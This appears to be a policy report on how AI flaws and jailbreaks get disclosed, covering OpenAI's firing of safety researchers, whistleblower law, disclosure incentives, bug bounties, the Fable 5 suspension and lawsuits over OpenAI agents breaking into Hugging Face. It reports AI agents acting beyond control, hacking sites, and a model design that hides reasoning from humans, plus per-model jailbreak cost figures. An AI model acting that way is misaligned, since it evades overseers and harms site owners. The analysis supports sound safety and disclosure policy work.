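After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked for an outside examination of what had happened from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had six days of access. They published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

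*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the roles of the three people OpenAI later dismissed. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's side of that investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The trouble seems to have started with a different matter, OpenAI's suspicion that someone had leaked information about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for humans to see. The technology site The Information had published an article about the model on September 1. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them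 to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

The dismissals became public on October 1, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that day. The three researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

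OpenAI later told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared with NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

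Each researcher reported a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He objected, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this and called the stated grounds a pretext. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not. All three denied giving The Information their concerns about Astra.

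OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three shared or which rule each of them broke. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the *Journal* reported a suspicion about model designs. No one has shown whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. The disappearing messages don't support either side, because many people use them for ordinary privacy and they delete evidence that could prove or disprove a leak.

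Different reasons for dismissing three people are not suspicious in themselves, since each could have broken a different rule. An employer may avoid giving details in public because it fears a defamation suit or because the details are secret, but these are poor reasons for refusing to tell the employee herself, as OpenAI did if Korbak's account is right. On the public evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. Neither side has described the case as a dismissal for disclosing a particular vulnerability, so it would be wrong to treat it as one.

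The dismissals can deter others even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Employees who know only that three colleagues talked to outside evaluators and then lost their jobs can't tell what conduct to avoid, so they may decide not to talk to evaluators at all. Wang warned those still at the company that "you could be next, without being told why".

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of November 13 and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives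 reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached executives internally but did not prevent the breach.

### What whistleblower law covers

A whistleblower law usually protects only certain kinds of workers who report certain kinds of problems to certain recipients. An employee who fails to meet any one of these conditions may have no protection.

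| Law | Who is covered | What they must report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct it | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees |
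| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected violation of law | A government body, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it | Reinstatement, lost pay and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions | Compensation and temporary relief under national law |
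| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or someone responsible inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| US securities law | Mainly employees of public companies; anyone may report to the SEC | A suspected securities violation | The SEC and, under one of the statutes, other federal bodies or a supervisor | Reinstatement and back pay, sometimes doubled; a share of large penalties |

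SB 53 fits AI safety work most closely, but its threshold is high. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. A universal jailbreak that allowed such help might qualify, but a chatbot that leaks conversations would not. Within its scope the law is fairly strong, because a company cannot use a contract to block a protected report. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

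European law covers more people and more kinds of problems. The whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting such breaches in November 2025. An employer who penalizes a whistleblower has to prove that the penalty had nothing to do with the report. But the protection comes from national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco can probably use the Commission's channel without gaining any protection from dismissal.

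Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It is still a proposal and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" narrowly, as a lapse that could let someone acquire the technology, for example by theft. A jailbreak would instead have to qualify as a danger that the company had failed to respond to. The bill would stop companies from using employment contracts to waive its protections.

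Securities law helps only if the flaw relates to something investors were entitled to know, such as a false claim about a product's safety. A separate federal provision gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover a report to a safety nonprofit.

### An outside evaluator and an unfixed jailbreak

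Suppose an engineer in California knows of a jailbreak that lets users generate convincing scam messages with her employer's model. It has gone unfixed for four months, which breaks no law. She describes it to an acquaintance at an independent evaluation organization, and her employer dismisses her.

She would very probably lose a whistleblower claim. The jailbreak is not serious enough for SB 53, and the state's general law covers only suspected violations. Even if the flaw were catastrophic, a private evaluator is not among the recipients listed in either law or in the federal bill. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI making this point about the OpenAI dismissals. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this did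 not make the firings right.

Her position would be better if the company had appointed her as its contact for the evaluator. She would then be disclosing with permission, and the dispute would be about how far that permission went. Korbak describes being in roughly this position. An employee in that role should ask the vendor for written instructions on what she may share and through which channels, because without them she has to guess.

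An engineer working in the EU might also have a better claim. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could reasonably suspect a breach if her employer ignored a serious jailbreak. A jailbreak that only produced scam messages might not be enough. She would still be safer reporting to a public authority than to an evaluator.

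### A contractor who publishes

If a contractor hired to test the same model posts the jailbreak online with a working example, SB 53 does not protect him, because it covers only employees. The federal bill would cover contractors but would not protect publication. The vendor can end his contract and sue him for breaching the non-disclosure agreement, though it may struggle to prove a large loss.

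The EU directive is the only one of these laws that could protect him. He would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act. He would normally have to report it to an authority first, and could publish only if the authority took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. He could skip this step if he reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger or that the authority would not deal with the report properly. Even then, he would need reasonable grounds to think that what he published was necessary to reveal the breach. A description of the flaw could meet that test, but it is hard to see why a working jailbreak would be necessary.

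The engineer has a much better moral case than the contractor, because an evaluator can check her claim and keep the technique secret, while the contractor has given it to anyone who wants to run a scam. California law treats them almost the same because neither chose an approved recipient.

### When employers need secrecy

Employers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Publishing a live exploit before there is a fix can harm users. Customer conversations belong to people who never agreed to have them used as evidence. Trade secrets can be worth billions of dollars, and a rule that protected any disclosure labelled "safety" would give a dishonest employee an easy excuse for selling them. OpenAI had particular reason to worry in September 2026, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

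These reasons support narrower duties than most confidentiality agreements impose. The duty to keep an exploit secret could end when the vendor fixes the flaw or after an agreed period, as in coordinated disclosure. If no fix exists, staff could still be free to describe the risk without revealing the technique. Customer data should stay confidential indefinitely, but an employee can usually report that a chatbot leaks conversations without copying any of them.

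Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety concerns. If Astra's design does hide some of its reasoning, the feature that worries a safety researcher is the same one a competitor would want to copy, and she could not explain the problem properly without revealing the secret. Restricting who may hear the concern makes more sense here than restricting what she may say. A vendor could name one or two evaluators, bind them to secrecy and let any employee raise a safety concern with them without asking a manager first. That would protect the design from competitors about as well as OpenAI's existing arrangements with METR and Redwood, and employees would know in advance whom they could talk to.

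## Loss of competitive advantage

A vendor that publishes a flaw may lose business even if nobody sues it. A competitor's sales staff can show the announcement to customers, and its engineers may learn from the details how the vendor's safeguards work. An outside researcher who reports a flaw privately may see another team publish it first, or may give up the chance to sell it. A security firm that sells protection against an attack loses part of its product once the vendor blocks that attack. Many researchers also depend on vendors for free access, grants or paid work.

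### Two companies with the same flaw

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbots that share a flaw, and both know about it. A company that warns its customers loses $2 million through repairs and embarrassment. A company that stays silent loses $4 million, because its customers take no precautions and suffer more attacks. If only one company warns its customers, they assume that the other chatbot is safe, and business worth $5 million moves to the silent company. The table gives each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

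| | Birch discloses | Birch stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder discloses** | Alder −2, Birch −2 | Alder −7, Birch +1 |
| **Alder stays silent** | Alder +1, Birch −7 | Alder −4, Birch −4 |

Alder is $3 million better off staying silent whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. So both stay silent and lose $4 million each, although they would lose only $2 million each if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to disclose together would not solve it unless someone could enforce the promise, because each company would gain by breaking it.

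The result depends on how many customers switch. If less than $2 million of business moved, each company would do better to disclose regardless of what the other did.

A legal duty to disclose would work if the expected penalty for silence exceeded $3 million. If regulators caught only one silent company in four, the fine would have to exceed $12 million. The duty would also have to cover both companies. If it applied only to Alder, Birch would stay silent and take Alder's customers, so Alder would have good reason to oppose the law.

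Confidential sharing prevents customers from switching, because they never hear about the flaw. Suppose receiving the other company's findings saves $1 million and preparing findings to share costs $200,000. If both share, each loses $3.2 million. This is better than mutual silence but worse than mutual disclosure, because customers still can't protect themselves. Each company could save $200,000 by taking without giving, but it would lose $800,000 on the next flaw if the other then stopped sharing. The arrangement can therefore last if the companies expect more shared flaws and can tell who is contributing. Telling who is contributing may be difficult, since neither knows what the other has withheld.

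### When a warning makes a rival speed up

A warning may also show rivals that they are falling behind. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch their systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

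*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a more elaborate game. A laboratory holds verified evidence of a dangerous capability, and only it knows how advanced its research is. If it issues a public warning, defenders can take precautions, but a rival may conclude that it needs to catch up, and so start its next training run earlier. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they warn less often.

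In one example with invented numbers, 18% of advanced laboratories that have such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Raising the reward for warnings increases the publication rates to 33% and 50% respectively, but the rival then speeds up every time, and the warnings make an accident more likely overall. A better option is to keep the smaller reward and let laboratories warn defenders through a confidential channel that the rival cannot see. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with the smaller reward alone.

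Compulsory publication, which would help Alder and Birch, could backfire in this example. The rival discounts voluntary warnings because it knows that advanced laboratories often keep quiet. Ding finds that if every laboratory had to publish, the rival would always speed up. Requiring laboratories to report confidentially to a regulator would avoid the problem, provided nothing leaked.

All this is theoretical, and Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The argument also applies better to dangerous capabilities than to most flaws, because a rival that hears a vendor's chatbot leaks conversations learns little about the vendor's research.

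### How investors react to software flaws

Most measurements of the cost of disclosure come from ordinary software. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal collected vulnerability reports from leading newspapers and industry sources and ran an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. They found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average, or $0.86 billion per vulnerability. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe, could expose confidential data or had no patch ready.

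These figures imply a typical company value of about $140 billion, so the dollar amount is a poor guide for small vendors. Newspapers also tend to cover the more serious flaws. Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from how many customers leave. The study does not show that competitors gained the business, which the Alder and Birch example assumes.

Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* describes a later, less formal analysis that found an average share price fall of 4%, much more than Telang and Wattal found. But affected companies recovered within a month, and 40% of those that disclosed a vulnerability saw no effect on their share price. A temporary fall might worry an executive about to sell shares, but it should matter much less to the company.

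Telang and Wattal also found that investors did not punish a vendor more severely when an outsider revealed the flaw than when the vendor did. A summary of Telang's work in an MIT database concludes that vendors are better off fixing flaws silently in routine updates. That conclusion is too strong, because a vendor that discloses a flaw itself can wait until it has a patch, whereas an outsider might publish before then, when the loss is larger. Ordinary software customers may also put off an update if they don't know it fixes something serious.

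The second objection is weaker for a commercial chatbot, because the vendor can update the model on its own servers without customers doing anything. This makes AI flaws easier to fix quietly, at least when a fix exists. No comparable event study of AI flaws seems to exist, and one would be hard to do for a company like Google, whose share price depends on much more than one model's safeguards.

### Whether candour wins customers

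The main argument for openness is that customers cannot inspect a model's safeguards, so they have to judge the vendor by its conduct. They may trust a vendor more if it admits its flaws, and may be angrier about a flaw it concealed. If enough customers thought this way, Alder would gain business by disclosing its flaws first.

There is little direct evidence that customers reward openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for "industry-leading transparency", citing its published system prompts and specifications for how its models should behave. This shows that openness can earn a good reputation with a safety nonprofit, but not that it brings in customers. The share-price evidence points slightly the other way, since investors who valued candour would presumably have reacted more harshly when someone else exposed the flaw than when the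 vendor did. Altman's remark suggests that warning about a powerful model can help advertise it, but disclosing a data leak is unlikely to have the same effect.

Independent testing may do more to make it unprofitable for companies to stay silent about vulnerabilities. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given field. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

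Once such a ranking is public, a vendor with weak safeguards gains less from keeping quiet about them, and one with strong safeguards can show customers a third-party test. But the ranking covers only resistance to certain attacks, so a vendor could still hide a leak or a biased hiring tool.

### What AI companies tell one another

Some AI companies already share information about flaws in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged a voluntary agreement among its members in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants. They can share vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological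 weapons.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to strengthen safeguards or design tests. The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. These protections should reassure a company that is willing to share a jailbreak but not the design of its next model.

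Unlike Ding's confidential channel, this arrangement sends a member's reports to its rivals. A member that reports a capability of concern tells its competitors what its model can do, so members have more reason to withhold these reports than reports of jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators.

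Outsiders can see very little of what the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing achieves. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information has helped them make their models safer. It does not disclose the flaws, who contributed them or how quickly anyone fixed them. Some secrecy is necessary because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers, but publishing the number of reports and the average repair time would be much less risky. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) asks for information on how much members use the Forum's channel.

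SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not among the six participants. Its model, Grok, was the easiest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. Google is a participant, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better, so access to shared findings does not guarantee strong safeguards. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes NVIDIA, had announced plans for a separate Shared AI Findings Exchange.

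These channels matter to outside researchers because many people who find a flaw in several companies' models report it to only one of them, if they report it at all, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). The other companies then depend on the one that received the report to pass it on.

A common severity scale could also benefit members. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If vendors adopt the scale, a competitor will find it harder to present a minor jailbreak as a disaster.

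### What a flaw is worth to its finder

Vendors pay the most for conventional security vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers up to $30,000 for most critical flaws in its main products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives Google's basic maximum for AI flaws as $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives a top payment of $30,000. In the about two years before it launched that programme, Google had paid a total of just over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

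The rewards for jailbreaks are smaller, and few vendors offer them. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its biological safeguards. Anthropic's maximum is $35,000. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

FAR.AI estimates that an attack on the two strongest models costs at least $14,000, not counting the work of building the tools. A $35,000 or $50,000 reward would cover that minimum but might not cover the full cost. Finding jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini is far cheaper, but SpaceXAI's and Google's bounties exclude them. Researchers can therefore earn money from jailbreaks mainly where they are hardest to find. Companies with weak safeguards might go over budget if they paid for every jailbreak, but they could start with a small reward and raise it as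 their models improved.

Private buyers do not seem to publish prices for AI jailbreaks, so it is unclear how far bounties fall short of them. Brokers have advertised millions of dollars for ways to break into phones. A typical jailbreak is probably worth much less, because free ones circulate on public forums and the vendor can block a new one overnight. A universal jailbreak for a well-defended model may be worth more. Anthropic itself has warned, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, that a malicious researcher may sell to the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

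Contests are another legal way to earn money. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its jailbreaking competition with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The total is more than any vendor's top bounty, but the winners share it.

### How the reward shrinks

A researcher may do all the work and receive nothing because someone else was faster. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its original $25,000 reward only for the first universal jailbreak that passed the test. If ten equally skilled teams had competed and one had succeeded, the average reward would have been $2,500 per team. Vendors have a fair reason for such rules, since friends could otherwise each submit the same flaw and share the proceeds.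 But a researcher usually cannot check a vendor's claim that it already knew about a flaw.

Narrow scopes also exclude some work. That OpenAI programme covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, so the same discovery in another product would not have qualified. Even a flaw within scope may earn little if the vendor disputes its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that vendors grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A vendor therefore has an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* raises the related problem that outsiders cannot find out which reports a vendor accepted or why.

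Poor reports written with AI have also made some software companies less welcoming to people who report bugs. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026. In October, Garland (2026) reported in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software. If vendors of AI models do the same, newcomers without a record of good reports will probably suffer most.

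For academics, publication is often a greater reward than payment. A 90-day embargo gives other teams time to find the flaw and publish first. An indefinite non-disclosure agreement is worse, because the researcher may never get to show the work to an employer or thesis committee. OpenAI's agreement for its biology bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants in such programmes may warn a second vendor whose model has the same flaw. They quote a potential participant who thought that signing such an agreement "is a lot to ask".

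Anthropic pays researchers for biological jailbreaks but restricts publication. For hacking-related jailbreaks, it opened a separate channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5. This channel offers no payment and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected vendors, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Even for biological jailbreaks, the danger of the details would not justify banning researchers from describing a repaired flaw in general terms.

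### Researchers who depend on vendors

Testing a commercial model at scale requires many queries, and vendors often help pay for them. Anthropic, for example, does not charge participants in its jailbreak bounty for test queries. OpenAI supports security research with grants, including small ones paid in credits for its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* reported in March 2025 that the company had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects. With so many applicants for each grant, a recipient who annoys the company may reasonably worry about being replaced.

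Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew funding because a researcher reported a flaw. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may soften a report or delay publication without being asked. FAR.AI has a reason to stay on good terms with many leading developers because it tests their unreleased models, but it still published a ranking that named the weakest models. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that even with its contacts, developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixes.

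A student whose thesis depends on one vendor's credits is less free to do the same. She could spread the risk by testing several vendors' models, or pay for the most sensitive experiments herself. She could afford some of these, such as a $58 universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, but probably not a search that costs more than $14,000.

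## When a disclosed flaw brings government action or lawsuits

If a report of an AI flaw reaches a regulator, a court or the press, the vendor may face a lawsuit or a ban on its product. Other vendors may then become less willing to admit their own flaws, and researchers may keep discoveries to themselves to avoid causing another ban. Even a researcher who doesn't risk losing her account or her job may stay silent because she expects the reaction to do more harm than the flaw.

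A few prominent cases can create this expectation, and two occurred in the summer of 2026. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models after a report of a jailbreak, and OpenAI faced investigations and lawsuits after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

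Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports in general terms that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. By the night of Thursday, June 11, senior officials in the Trump administration knew about the researchers' report.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat it would not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality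 immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

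### Whether the bypass justified a ban

The government did not detail its concern in its letter. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An administration official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the ban by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

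Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had already called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

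Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but outside specialists agreed with it. The company asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. She found the bypass easy, but thought the work it unlocked was what defenders needed from AI every day. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) also describes an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. About 100 security professionals signed it, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Sophos. They asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

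On the evidence, this particular bypass did not justify a ban. But Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the government's concern, because a safeguard that fails on an easy task might also fail on a hard one. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had reached only into that margin. Testers had also spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. A short pause to check whether the technique went further would have been reasonable. Officials said they had first asked Anthropic to pull the model, but if Anthropic's source is right, they gave it little time and no information to judge the request with.

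Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier suggests she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders. The day after Fable's return, she published a post arguing that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down.

### How the report reached the White House

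Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also develops competing models. Accounts differ on how its report came to the government's attention. Sources told Axios that Amazon had called administration officials to share it, and that at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. Kahn reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed the matter with the White House by phone. Amazon would not confirm any of this, but its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which leaves open the possibility that officials approached Amazon first.

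It is also unclear why Amazon tested Fable's safeguards and when it first told Anthropic what it had found, so it is hard to say whether it followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. If Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond, or honestly believed the danger was urgent, it had a good reason to warn the government.

A ban could help Amazon's own models, but it could also reduce the value of its investment and annoy its cloud customers, so its motive can't be inferred from its interests. There is no public evidence that it wanted a ban. Still, a company that can get a competitor's model withdrawn by calling the White House has a reason to exaggerate a flaw. Officials who get such a call should ask someone without a stake in the outcome to check the claim.

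Politics may also have played a part. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer had angered the administration, which regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of CISA, endorsed her analysis, which apparently made matters worse. If this is accurate, a researcher cannot predict the government's reaction from a flaw's severity alone.

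One person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would avoid crossing the White House. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

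Anthropic responded by promising to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them earlier access to models and safeguards. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and opened a new channel for reports. So the ban seems to have increased private disclosure to the government, at least in Anthropic's commitments. But it probably made public disclosure less attractive, because a vendor that has seen a product taken off the market over a minor jailbreak has good reason not to publicize the next one.

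### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 the tester known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the risk of "more model bans". "More" presumably refers to the suspension of Fable 5. Pliny is best known for publishing jailbreaks of new models, so general caution about disclosure is unlikely to explain the decision.

Withholding a working universal jailbreak from the public is usually right, because attackers could use it before the vendor responds. If Pliny had cited that danger and sent the details to the vendor, this would have been ordinary coordinated disclosure.

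Fear of a ban could discourage private reports as well as public ones. Amazon's report was not public when it reached the White House, so a researcher who has followed the Fable case may doubt that telling only the vendor, or a trusted partner, will keep a finding from officials. The fear may also persist after the vendor has fixed the flaw, when publishing a general description would do little harm and could help other vendors.

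Whether Pliny's decision was harmful depends mostly on whether the vendor got the details. Users probably lost little from the delay in public disclosure if it did, but otherwise the vendor had less chance of fixing the flaw before an attacker found it independently. Outsiders also cannot check the claim while the details are secret, so the jailbreak may have been less universal than Pliny believed.

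Pliny's reasoning is understandable either way. A ban takes a useful model away from everyone, including people who use it to repair software, so a tester who expects one might sincerely conclude that staying silent about a flaw does less damage. A more proportionate government response would be the best way to change that calculation, while criticizing individual testers is unlikely to achieve much.

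### OpenAI's disclosure and the lawsuits that followed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI said it learned it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. The OpenAI and METR reports followed on August 26.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers had found more incidents. That month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

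Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued on September 29, relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws, in this case mainly the state's computer-crime statute. LASST wants its legal fees and court orders forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorization, including through its agents, but it is not asking for damages. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it had acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not.

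To sue under this law, LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association, provided the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably argue that explaining AI incidents is part of an AI safety group's normal work.

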